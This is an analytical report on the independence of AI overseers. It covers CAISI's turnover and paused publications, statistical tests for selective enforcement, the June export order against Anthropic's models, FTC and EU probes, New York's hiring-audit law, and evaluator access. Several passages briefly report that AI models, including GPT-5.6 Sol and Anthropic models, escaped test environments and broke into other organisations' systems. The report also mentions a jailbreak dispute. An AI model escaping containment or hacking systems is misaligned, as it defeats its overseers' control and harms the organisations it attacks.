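| Head | Time in post | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Elizabeth Kelly | February 2024 to February 2025 | Left soon after the change of president |
| Unclear | February 2025 to April 2026 | |
| Collin Burns | A few days in April 2026 | The Commerce Department replaced him |
| Chris Fall | April to July 2026 | Resigned |
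| Arvind Raman (acting) | Since July 2026 | Also directs NIST |

SIIA's *Request for Comment on NIST 800-1* (2024), a September letter from a software trade association, addresses Kelly as executive director. It is harder to establish who headed the centre in the fourteen months after she left. A March presentation by NIST (2026) names Andrew Kane as chief of staff, but that doesn't establish who the head was.

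Accounts of Burns's removal differ. Khanna (2026), a letter to Lutnick from the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna, says Burns was removed four days into his tenure. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reports that the department chose Fall while Burns was still going through the hiring process. If so, Burns may never have held the post.

Three departures in the 2.8 or so years from February 2024 to early December 2026 is a turnover rate of about 1.1 a year. That is more than four times the upper threshold for central banks and higher than even Argentina's 0.93. Without Burns, the rate is about 0.7. Both rates would be higher if any permanent head came and went during the unclear period.

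Such a short record needs to be interpreted with care, though. If directors of a healthy centre leave on average once every four years, and the departures are independent of one another, three or more would occur in 2.8 years about 3.5 percent of the time, and two or more about 16 percent of the time. So the strength of the evidence depends heavily on whether a man who served only four days counts as a director.

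The reasons for the three departures matter as well as the rate, and on this evidence only Burns's looks political. Kelly led the institute under President Biden and left within weeks of President Trump's inauguration. Cukierman and Webb (1995), in *Political Influence on the Central Bank*, treated prompt replacement after a change of government as a sign of political vulnerability, but in Washington it is also routine. Khanna writes that many people attribute Burns's removal to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic, his former employer. If they are right, his removal was political. The reason for Fall's departure is unknown. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) called it abrupt, and the Commerce Department confirmed that he had resigned, but Khanna's letter refers to reports that the White House had pushed him out.

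Leadership vacancies also occur outside AI. Scientific American's *Trump administration ousts top NIH infectious disease leaders* reports that 16 of the 27 institutes and centres of the National Institutes of Health, the government's medical research agency, had no permanent director. At 14 of those 16, the director had left or lost their job after Trump took office. CAISSI's vacancy is therefore weak evidence of special pressure on AI testing. The comparison doesn't rule out political pressure on the centre, since the medical institutes may be under the same pressure.

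**Publication.** On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order on AI security. According to Budd's (2026) letter to two White House officials, the order told the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency to set up a classified process for measuring what AI models can do in cyberattacks. The NSA's director decides when to share the results with developers and researchers. A week later, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the government put the order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the story, which named National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as one of the officials behind the instruction and reported that some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

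One legitimate reason for such a pause is that a report explaining how a model breaks into networks could help an attacker. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, accepted the security concern in his letter but asked the White House to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible".

ABC News reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research, but NIST's list of the centre's work shows that it continued to publish some. After the reported instruction, CAISI (2026) published an assessment, completed on 8 July, of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. It found that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) at its release. This finding was very likely unwelcome to an administration committed to American leadership in AI. Later that month, CAISI and its British counterpart, UK AISI, published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary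 Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a study of another Chinese model. The list also includes an item on a Z.ai model released in August, advice on handling incidents during AI training and testing, and a draft guide open for public comment until February 2027.

Khanna cites reports that the latest assessments of Chinese models leave out results on propaganda and censorship, even though the administration told the centre in its own AI Action Plan to study both topics and publish "as appropriate". He also asks why the centre removed documents about its testing agreements with companies.

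The list also has a longer gap in evaluations of American models. It includes a joint British and American test of OpenAI's o1 before its release, dated December 2024, when the centre was still the AI Safety Institute. Every later evaluation of a named model on the list concerns a Chinese one. If the list is a fair guide, published evaluations of American models had become rare or had stopped well before June 2026, and a count of all publications would have hidden the change. The count needs to be split by whose model the centre tested, because independence from Chinese companies is little evidence of independence from American ones or from the White House.

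Secrecy has also grown elsewhere in the government. Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) describes a similar change at the Pentagon's office for weapons testing, for which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had earlier proposed $300 million in cuts. Congress put that office in charge of live-fire tests in 1986, after Army officials allegedly misled lawmakers about an armoured vehicle's performance. As with the vacancies, a similar change at another agency makes it less likely that AI companies caused the one at CAISI.

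**The reporting line.** Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a 12 October report by The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. They would answer to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office. Lutnick had invited both men to help run the centre about six months earlier. If this account is right, Cairncross already shared control of the centre when he reportedly told it to stop publishing.

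The centre still formally belongs to NIST, but in November the Associated Press described it as reporting informally to a White House office, an arrangement that no organisation chart would show.

An observer who watched only the centre's budget would have missed all of this and seen a small, stable agency throughout 2026. In 2024 Congress set aside up to $10 million for the centre's predecessor, about as much as the centre gets today. In a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), members of the House asked for more money for NIST and the centre. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that a draft bill would authorise $100 million, and that in June lawmakers tried to add an amount closer to that to another bill, but a procedural rule stopped them.

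### How much of this is on the record?

Named Commerce Department spokespeople confirmed Fall's resignation and Raman's acting role, and anyone can count the publications on NIST's website. The other claims are less certain because they come from unnamed sources. Some told the Wall Street Journal about the order to stop publishing. A White House spokeswoman neither confirmed nor denied the order, telling the paper that many agencies were contributing to Trump's AI agenda. A White House official described the planned move to the White House, and a senior Commerce official described Lutnick's earlier invitation. Two former officials told the Associated Press about the informal reporting line and asked not to be named.

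The letters from Budd and Khanna don't independently confirm these points, because both cite press reports, but they do show that members of both parties are concerned about the centre. The two stories about the reporting line are somewhat stronger together than either alone, because one relies on current officials and the other on former ones, and because the White House official defended the plan instead of denying it.

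### Two readings of the move

The official told The Information that coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring the centre's leaders closer to where the White House makes decisions on AI. This argument is worth taking seriously, because a centre with $10 million and no power to compel anyone has little independence worth protecting if nobody acts on its findings. If the president's staff backed the centre, companies might be more reluctant to refuse it access to a model. The centre already has a role in the government's framework for testing advanced models before release, and White House support could also bring it more money.

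The critics who fear politicised findings could also be right, because the two sides are talking about power over different actors. Moving closer to the president could give the centre more power over AI companies but less over the president. It would then check a company effectively when the White House wanted it to, but not when the White House wanted the company left alone.

If the move brings the centre influence and money, its next budgets should grow, it should get a permanent director, and companies should delay or change models after its tests. If the move is mainly about control, the budget should stay flat and unfavourable results on American models should remain unpublished, including those that would not help an attacker. So far the budget is flat and the permanent director's post is vacant. But the plan to move the officials is only two months old, so it is too early to test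 fairly whether the move will bring influence and money.

The evidence for capture by industry is weaker. Two of the centre's three known directors had ties to Anthropic. Burns had worked there and at OpenAI, and Kelly joined the company after she left the centre. Both would look suspect in a count of job moves, but Burns seems to have lost the post because of his past, and nobody has shown that Kelly's institute treated Anthropic leniently. OpenAI called for a stronger centre shortly before the reported order to stop publishing. The company may have had its own reasons, such as preferring one friendly federal tester to many state regulators. Still, its public request makes it harder to show that industry set out to weaken the centre, and Carpenter's third requirement is not met.

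The case for growing political control is much stronger, because the dismissal, the reporting line and the order on publication all support it. Whether this amounts to political capture depends on whether anyone has changed or suppressed a finding for reasons outside the centre's mandate, which is not yet public. It is also unclear whether the centre has become hollow, since its actual power over American companies was never large and nobody outside the centre has measured it. The most useful missing evidence would be a dated list of its tests of American models, with what each company did in response. The centre could publish this without revealing any dangerous detail.

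### What to record

An observer could use the measures below to track any public overseer of AI. Most of the data already exist, but some would require a legal request or a new duty to disclose.

| Sign | What to record | Where the data would come from |
|---|---|---|
| Tenure | Start and end dates of every head, the length of any fixed term, and the stated and reported reasons for leaving | Official announcements, archived staff pages, press reports, letters from legislators |
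| Vacancies | Months without a permanent head, and the share of senior posts with acting staff, compared with similar agencies | Organisation charts saved at regular intervals, staff directories, freedom-of-information requests |
| Reporting lines | Who can instruct the head, approve a report or reassign staff, both on paper and in practice | Founding documents and delegation orders; testimony under oath or an inspector general's inquiry for informal arrangements |
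| Budget | Money requested, granted and actually spent each year, adjusted for inflation and set against the number of models tested | Budget requests, appropriations laws and spending reports |
| Publication gaps | Days from a completed test to its publication, and the share of tests published, split by the developer's country and by whether the result was unfavourable | The agency's website and web archives for what appeared; a mandatory register of completed tests for what did not |
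| Staff moves | Previous and next employers, the dates of job talks, and which companies' models each person tested | Financial disclosures, ethics filings and professional profiles; for senior EU officials, the Commission's yearly report on jobs after leaving; internal case assignments, which an auditor could check in confidence |

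## How would selective enforcement show in the record?

A regulator that has lost its independence may still bring plenty of cases, so an observer looking for selective enforcement also has to study the cases it did not bring. For example, Turkey's tax office fined the Doğan media group in 2009, and Doğan may have owed some of the money. Whether the fine was fair also depends on how the office treated media groups with similar accounts that were friendlier to the government.

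Suppose a law gives AI companies 15 days to report a serious incident, and ten companies report late. If the regulator punishes none of them, the problem is *non-enforcement*. If it has staff for only two cases and picks the two delays that endangered the most people, it is setting priorities, as every regulator must. *Selective enforcement* means applying a rule to some parties but not to others who acted similarly, for reasons unrelated to the rule. The regulator would be doing this if it fined two companies because their chief executives had criticised the minister and ignored others that were just as late. Proving that the two companies broke the law wouldn't show that the regulator chose them fairly. And if their delays were also the most dangerous, the record would contain the same two fines whatever the regulator's motive.

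### Four tests

The simplest test divides the number of actions against a company, or a group of companies, by the number of its known violations. A regulator that acts on five of ten known violations by critics but only one of ten by supporters should explain the difference. However, regulators influence which violations become known. Suppose critics and supporters each commit 20 violations, but inspectors visit the critics more often and find ten of their violations and only two of the supporters'. The regulator then fines half of each. Its rate per known violation is 50 percent for both groups, although it fined critics for a quarter of their actual violations and supporters for a twentieth. The count of violations should therefore come from somebody the regulator doesn't control, such as victims or independent researchers.

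A second test compares two companies that did much the same thing at about the same time under the same rule, when only one had annoyed the government. The US Supreme Court required this kind of comparison in *United States v. Armstrong* (1996). The defendants, who were black, alleged that federal prosecutors had charged them with crack cocaine offences because of their race. They showed that in all 24 similar cases the local public defender's office closed in 1991, the defendant was black. The court held that this did not entitle them even to see the prosecutors' files, because they had not identified anyone of another race whom the prosecutors could have charged but didn't. That requirement is hard to meet, because the best evidence of who wasn't charged is often in those files.

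Delay can also reveal favouritism if the comparison includes open cases. Suppose a regulator took 20, 30 and 40 days to act against three critics. It acted against one supporter after 30 days, but its cases against two others have been open for 200 days. Finished cases took an average of 30 days in both groups, so comparing only those would miss the difference.

The last test is whether the regulator's stated reasons predict whom it targets. An observer writes the reasons down as a rule, applies the rule to every company, and compares the resulting list with the actual targets. If adding "has criticised the government" to the rule makes the predictions much better, the stated reasons are probably incomplete. The stated reasons should also predict when an action ends. The test works best when the regulator published its reasons before it acted, because anyone can write a rule afterwards that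 fits the cases already chosen.

### What three cases can prove

Only a handful of companies build the most advanced models, so a regulator can end up acting only against the government's critics by chance. Suppose there are six such companies, three of them critics, and the regulator acts against those three. If it had picked companies at random, the first would have been a critic with probability 3/6, the second with probability 2/5 and the third with probability 1/4, which multiply to 1 in 20. If it had acted against only two companies, the probability that both were critics would be 3/6 × 2/5, or 1 in 5.

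Even a regulator that targeted critics every time could not produce a pattern with less than a 1 in 20 probability of arising by chance, because it would run out of critics after three companies. It could act against the same companies again, but a second case often grows out of the first and so adds less evidence than an independent case would.

The calculation also assumes that all six companies were equally likely to attract attention. If each critic had twice as many violations as each of the other companies, and the chance of action rose in proportion, all three actions would fall on critics about one time in seven even without bias. The label "critic" is also unreliable. A chief executive may praise the president in spring and attack a policy in autumn, and an observer who knows the outcome can usually find some trait that the targets share. Someone who tries five unrelated groupings,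 each with a 1 in 20 chance of a false pattern, will find at least one such pattern 23 percent of the time. The list of critics should therefore be drawn up before anyone looks at the enforcement record.

Selective enforcement is much easier to detect when there are more companies. If half of 20 companies were critics and a regulator picked six of the 20 at random to act against, the chance that all six were critics would be about 1 in 185. There are fewer than 20 leading AI developers, so the evidence about them has to come mostly from the details of each case.

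### The June order against Anthropic

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to cut off every foreign national from its two most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone. It restored global access to Fable on 1 July, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*.

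The legal form of the order makes the first test hard to apply. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog, the letter was an "is informed" notice under the export rules, which requires a company to get a licence once officials have told it that it needs one. Anthropic had therefore not broken a rule, and neither had rivals that received no letter. The sensible denominator is the number of models as dangerous as Fable. It is also unsettled whether a company "exports" anything when its model answers a foreigner's question. If it does, most American developers export constantly, and officials can choose which of them to send a letter.

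They had respectable grounds for their choice. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* reports a disagreement over a possible jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards that an adversary might exploit. The host of the podcast ChinaTalk called the facts unclear, but the account given there was that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had phoned the administration the day before about jailbreaks his company had found. Amazon is a large investor in Anthropic, so malice is an unlikely motive for the call. Two days before the order, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*, Anthropic's own chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called Mythos the "emblematic example" of the threat such models pose to national security.

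But in the same essay Amodei called for mandatory testing by outsiders, and the administration had made opposition to AI regulation central to its policy. The administration was also already in a bitter dispute with his company, Anthropic. The Defense Department had been fighting since February to label it a "supply chain risk", according to Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The think tank is a severe critic of Trump, so its concession that the action against Mythos "may have been legitimate" carries some weight.

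The best available evidence of selective enforcement is the comparison between Fable and GPT-5.5. According to Keeping Pace News' *Lessons Being Learned with Fable*, signatories who opposed the restriction claimed that several widely available models had similar capabilities, naming OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the Chinese model Kimi 2.7, and Anthropic's own Opus and Sonnet. Scenarica's *The Kill Switch* notes that the government did not shut down GPT-5.5. If the signatories were right, the stated danger does not explain why the government shut down Fable but not GPT-5.5.

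Their list also weakens the theory that the government simply wanted to hurt Anthropic, because Opus and Sonnet stayed on the market too. An official with a grudge might have settled for removing the company's best products, but an official who believed that only the newest models crossed a line would have removed the same ones. To settle the dispute, someone would have to try the same jailbreak on all the models and compare what each did. The Commerce Department's own testing centre could run that comparison, but people would question its independence.

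A single order provides almost no statistical evidence of selective enforcement. If Anthropic was the only critic among six leading companies, an order issued at random would fall on it one time in six. Lee (2026), writing about the next case, saw a way to learn more.

### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

On 26 June, two weeks after the order, OpenAI launched its GPT-5.6 models for a small group of partners only. It had planned a general release but limited the launch at the government's request. In *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (2026), Lee took this to mean that Washington was adopting a policy for the whole industry rather than singling out Anthropic. If the request to OpenAI counts as a second action, the chance that Anthropic would be among the two companies affected rises to one in three, which makes its inclusion even less suspicious than before.

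However, Anthropic had to withdraw products that customers were already using, while OpenAI agreed to a delay before launch. This difference may only mean that officials had learned to raise their concerns earlier. It may also mean, as the Center for American Progress argues, that OpenAI had seen what happened to Anthropic and did not want to test how voluntary the request was. That would be a sign of pressure on the whole industry, which is a different complaint from favouritism. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI objected to making such a process "the long-term default".

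Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch, twelve days after the preview began. Anthropic waited nineteen days, but the one-week difference means little because the government had started looking at GPT-5.6 before the preview, and nobody outside the process knows how long before.

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased prototype had escaped from a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, as the law firm Spencer Fane recounts. No export order against OpenAI has become public, but its case is a poor match for Anthropic's. Both involve the danger of cyberattacks, and an actual break-in might seem to justify at least as strong a response. However, cutting off foreign customers would not have stopped a model from escaping during OpenAI's own tests, and Anthropic's models had escaped during tests too.

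An observer would need the government's rule to apply the test of stated reasons, and the government has kept that rule secret. Conner (2026) points out in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders do not know which models the administration's testing framework covers or who has access to the framework. It is also unclear whether companies under the framework may share their models with foreign governments. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August, according to the Center for American Progress analysis, also by Conner. Trump had expressly disclaimed any mandatory licensing in the executive order behind it.

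Some of this secrecy is easy to defend. RUSI notes that a classified threshold determines which models the framework covers, and publishing it could reveal to adversaries which abilities worry American officials most. But Conner worries that nobody could detect abuse. For example, the government could let one political party use a new model before an election while making the other wait, or hold back a rival of a company in which the president's family had invested. He does not claim that either has happened.

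Axios' *AI+ Government* describes a series of interventions in particular companies, made without clear rules, and Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the system "arbitrary" and "post-hoc". An arbitrary system is not necessarily biased, but outsiders cannot tell whether it is while the rule is secret. Spencer Fane describes the commitments involved in ending the controls on Anthropic as bilateral, which also leaves other developers unsure what would satisfy officials.

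The government could keep the threshold classified and still publish a register showing when each company submitted a model, when the model was cleared and the type of any restriction. After a dozen entries, outsiders could begin to compare waiting times. An inspector general with the right security clearance could check whether the decisions matched the secret threshold.

### The Federal Trade Commission's probes

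The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) began investigating AI companies for possible consumer protection violations in the summer of 2026. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reports that the agency confirmed the subpoenas in October and had reportedly asked for documents on incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. It said it had also demanded testimony from people at other AI companies, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

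This looks fairly even-handed so far. Both companies had disclosed that their models broke into other organisations' systems, and a consumer regulator has good reason to ask whether a company's safety promises match its practice. The suspicion arises because being investigated is itself a burden. Anthropic said the probe could bring significant expense and force changes in how it designs its models, so an agency can put pressure on a critic for years without having to prove a violation. A count of fines would miss this pressure. A better record would list the demands each company received, how many of its people had to testify, and how long its case stayed open, and compare these with its known incidents.

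The record can also be biased without any political motive. OpenAI and Anthropic reported incidents themselves, and a rival that kept quiet about similar ones would have a clean record and perhaps no subpoena. Scenarica considers it most likely that companies will respond to the June order by disclosing less about safety to avoid regulation. This is only a newsletter's forecast, but if it is right, the number of known violations will fall and every test that relies on it will become less reliable.

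### Europe's first cases

In the EU, enforcement may be biased by a company's nationality. The AI Office has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, and the Commission can fine a company up to 3 percent of its yearly sales. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the office was looking into OpenAI and Anthropic by mid-October. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or slip to January. The Commission has confirmed only that it sent both companies requests for information and is assessing their replies.

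Both targets are American, and European competitors would benefit if either had to pay a large fine. But both had also admitted to serious break-ins, and the Commission seems to be handling them in the same way and at the same pace. Showing bias would require a European developer whose models had done something similar and whom the Commission had left alone, and no such case has come to light.

Others may worry that the Commission will do too little. The AI Act exempts research, and both companies' incidents happened during testing. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, but legal experts questioned in October whether the law covers such research. If it doesn't, the Commission would be following the law by dropping the cases. The exemption seems easier to claim for OpenAI's unreleased prototype than for GPT-5.6 Sol,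 which the company had begun to release in June.

The pace of enforcement is not suspicious yet. Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, the Commission opened its first formal case, against X, in December 2023, about four months after the law began to bind the largest platforms. The first fine took another two years. A long silence after an American trade threat would be stronger evidence of selective enforcement, as would one company's case stalling while another's moved ahead on similar evidence.

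### New York's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 has caused employers little trouble. Since July 2023, employers that use certain automated tools to hire or promote people have had to get the tools independently audited each year for bias by race and sex, publish the results, and tell candidates about the tool. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, with fines of up to $1,500 per violation per day.

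*Null Compliance* (2024) describes the first large check on whether employers obeyed. In October and November 2023, 155 students searched for the required documents as job seekers would, spending up to 30 minutes on each of 391 employers. The researchers chose the employers at random from a list of 511, mostly firms that had hired Cornell graduates, so the sample is skewed towards professional jobs. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Among the 267 employers with open jobs in the city, 14 had posted a report and 12 a notice.

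The remaining employers are not necessarily breaking the law. The law covers a tool only if its output largely determines a decision, for example by counting for more than any other factor, and employers judge this for themselves. An employer without a report may use no such tool, may have decided that the law doesn't apply, or may be hiding a bad result. Of 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The researchers use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders can count the employers that comply but not those that violate the law, and so cannot calculate enforcement actions per known violation.

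The published reports probably overrepresent tools with good results. Auditors compute an *impact ratio*, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. If a tool passes 50 percent of men and 35 percent of women, the ratio for women is 0.7. American employment lawyers treat anything below 0.8 as a warning sign. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the published reports were below 0.8, but auditors told researchers in a companion study that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level. Some auditors also had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. By early November 2024, Gerchick and colleagues (2025) had found only 44 public reports.

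In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how New York City enforced Local Law 144, its AI hiring law, from July 2023 to June 2025, and judged the enforcement "ineffective". The auditors phoned the city's hotline with test complaints, and 75 percent of the calls never reached the department that enforces the law, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). One caller was told to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law, Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. A low number of complaints was therefore not evidence that employers were complying.

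The auditors also repeated the department's review of 32 companies and found at least 17 potential problems, while the department had found one. If all 17 were real, the department had caught about 6 percent of them. The companies came from lists of employers that had already published an audit, so the review could not cover employers that had published none. As a result, employers that tried to comply were more likely to face questions than those that published nothing.

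Sources disagree on whether the department could have done more. *Null Compliance* states that the law gives it no power to investigate on its own initiative, while the comptroller's auditors concluded that it may do so but rarely does. The department's reply supports the auditors, since it defended its reliance on complaints by citing limited resources, not a lack of legal power. It also said there was no evidence of widespread violations, but that is a weak defence because it had barely looked for them.

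Enforcement was close to zero for everybody, so nothing here suggests that the city was protecting its friends. Enforcement had also been weak from the start, which makes the law a case of non-enforcement rather than of power being taken away. The department accepted 10 of the auditors' 13 recommendations in full and one in part, promising clearer instructions, better complaint tracking and more thorough reviews. It declined to study why so few people complain or to set up a way to find unreported violations.

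## When is an open process tilted?

A regulator can apply a rule evenly to every company and still favour one side, if that side had the most say in writing the rule. A *tilted process* is formally open to everyone, but its conditions favour one side. The idea comes from Levitsky and Way's book *Competitive Authoritarianism* (2010), where they use it to explain how some governments keep winning elections without stuffing ballot boxes. They look at access to money and other resources, access to the media, and access to the law, meaning whether courts and election authorities treat both sides alike. In Hungary's 2022 election, for example, the opposition's candidate for prime minister, Péter Márki-Zay, was free to run, but state television gave him five minutes of airtime in the whole campaign.

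Incumbents have some advantage in every democracy because they are better known and raise money more easily. Levitsky and Way therefore call a playing field uneven only when incumbents abuse the state so much that their opponents struggle to organise and compete, a threshold that takes judgement to apply.

In AI, a tilted process usually favours the companies, and much of their advantage comes from owning the models that others want to inspect or regulate. They can also pay engineers to attend years of meetings. An outside evaluator that isn't allowed to publish a finding is in much the same position as a political party without airtime, and one with no legal right to see a model has to ask the company for permission.

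### Writing the rules

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets out how developers can comply with the AI Act. Nearly 1,000 participants, including companies, academics, publishers and civil-society groups, joined the drafting between September 2024 and July 2025. Independent experts chaired the four working groups and produced three drafts before the final text. Model developers also had separate workshops with the chairs. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate lobbying, objected in *Coded for Privileged Access* (2025) that other participants had much less contact with the chairs.

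The Commission had announced the workshops openly and explained that the developers would be the ones following the code. Their role is a good reason to ask them what is feasible, but a weaker reason to keep others from hearing and responding to their answers.

The code is voluntary, so developers could also threaten not to sign it. Nobody else, including civil-society groups, had this leverage. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, while Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the whole code.

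Neither side got everything it wanted in the final text. Early drafts included large-scale discrimination among the risks that developers of the most capable models must assess. The third draft made assessing it optional, despite protests from rights groups, and the final code makes assessment compulsory for four risks: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. But the code still calls for outside evaluation of these models, which some developers had resisted. A developer can skip it if the model is about as safe as one already assessed, or if a proper search finds no qualified evaluator. These two clauses are not enough to show which side gained more overall.

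Technical standards receive less attention than the code but may matter as much, because a company that follows a standard endorsed by the EU is presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the AI Act. JTC 21, a joint committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, writes these standards. Corporate Europe Observatory counted 143 members in *Bias Baked In* (2025), of whom 55 percent came from companies or consultancies and 9 percent from civil society. National standards bodies cast the formal votes, and European consumer groups and trade unions can comment but not vote.

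Having a majority of company employees doesn't prove the committee is tilted, since most people who know how to build AI work for companies. Research outside AI offers some evidence about results. Yackee and Yackee, in *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), compared about 1,700 comments on 40 American federal rules with the changes agencies then made. Businesses sent more than half of the comments. The larger their share, the more likely an agency was to move the final rule in the direction they wanted. This may reflect agency bias or better information in the businesses' comments.

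### An invented adoption rate

The same ambiguity affects the most obvious sign of a tilted drafting process, which is the share of each group's requested changes that the drafters adopt:

adoption rate = changes adopted ÷ changes requested

Suppose companies request 40 changes to a draft safety code and the drafters adopt 19, while citizens' groups request 60 and the drafters adopt 11. The adoption rates are 48 percent and 18 percent. That gap could come from favouritism, but it could also come from the kinds of changes each side requested. Some requests only correct a mistake, such as a definition that contradicts another clause, while others would change what developers have to do.

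| Who asked | Corrections adopted | Changes of duty adopted | All requests adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 18 of 30 (60%) | 1 of 10 (10%) | 19 of 40 (48%) |
| Citizens' groups | 6 of 10 (60%) | 5 of 50 (10%) | 11 of 60 (18%) |

The drafters treated both groups identically within each type of request. Companies did better overall only because they mostly asked for corrections, which are easier to accept. Differences in the quality of proposals can have the same effect. If one group sends carefully worded clauses and another sends general complaints, fair drafters will adopt more from the first.

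The conclusion would be different if the drafters had adopted five of the ten changes of duty that companies requested and still only five of the 50 that citizens' groups requested. If all 60 requests had been equally good, companies would get five or more of the ten successes by chance less than 1 percent of the time. To check whether the requests were equally good, an observer could remove the names, ask a mixed panel to rate each request, and compare only requests with similar ratings.

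Comparing how often drafters adopt requests of equal quality shows whether they treated those requests fairly, but it hides the unequal conditions under which groups wrote them. A low-quality proposal may itself result from the tilt, because a small charity that can't afford an engineer and has never examined a model's internals will probably write worse technical clauses than Google. An observer should therefore also record how many paid hours each group could put in and how many meetings it had with the drafters. The adoption rate also misses the influence of a company that got its wording into the first draft, since that company has nothing left to request.

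Standards committees already collect much of the data. Their usual comment form has a row for each comment, showing its type (general, technical or editorial), the national body that sent it and the committee's response. The form doesn't show who wrote the comment. Adding the author's employer would make it possible to calculate adoption rates by type of participant for each type of comment.

### Testing by consent

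Bloomberg has described the UK AI Security Institute, Britain's government testing centre, as the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). But the institute can't compel a company to share a model, and changing that would take a new law (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*).

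In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the British institute until the US government had tested them. Anthropic did not give the institute Mythos 5.1. This was the second time in a month that the company had declined to submit a model, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026). A senior American official said the aim was to make sure that US systems were secure before partners received the models. That is a reason for the institute to wait. Waiting does little harm if the American tests finish early, but if they last until release, the institute has no time to test the model beforehand.

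The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had reversed its decision, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access returned after 17 days, which is the time between the first news report and the Telegraph's. The interruption was probably longer, because the official described the request as existing policy for "every new frontier model". The institute's formal powers didn't change during this time. Its access depended on the goodwill of the companies, which were listening to a government that the institute doesn't answer to.

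The American centre's voluntary agreements are just as fragile. The Next Web points out that a company can withdraw at any time. Google, Microsoft and xAI joined OpenAI and Anthropic in making these agreements in May 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Google, Microsoft to Give US Agency Early Access to AI Models* (2026).

The number of days an evaluator has with a model before its release is a simple sign of how much consent is worth. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which grades AI companies on safety, records that the British institute got access to an early version of one model on 22 September 2025. The model was probably Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released on 29 September, so the testers would have had about a week. For Mythos 5.1 the number was zero. A falling number over several releases would be a warning, although a company might also give less time for a minor update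 that needs little new testing.

The number is becoming less useful now that models have broken into other organisations' systems during testing. Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its public release, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Apollo argues that such tests could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. A better measure would count the days from when a company's own staff begin using a model to when an outsider can examine it.

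### What the September promises changed

In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the access of an employee, and on 12 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. Six days later, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). It has five conditions:

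- Evaluators are independent, with full control over what they write and no other significant business with the company.
- Each company takes in several organisations with different expertise, and they may say where they disagree.
- Evaluators can publish their findings, their evidence and the terms of their access, subject only to limited and temporary redactions.
- The company can't retaliate against an unflattering conclusion, and the evaluator's funding is safe if it reaches one.
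- Evaluators see what senior staff doing similar work would see.

On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like" access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on its equipment.

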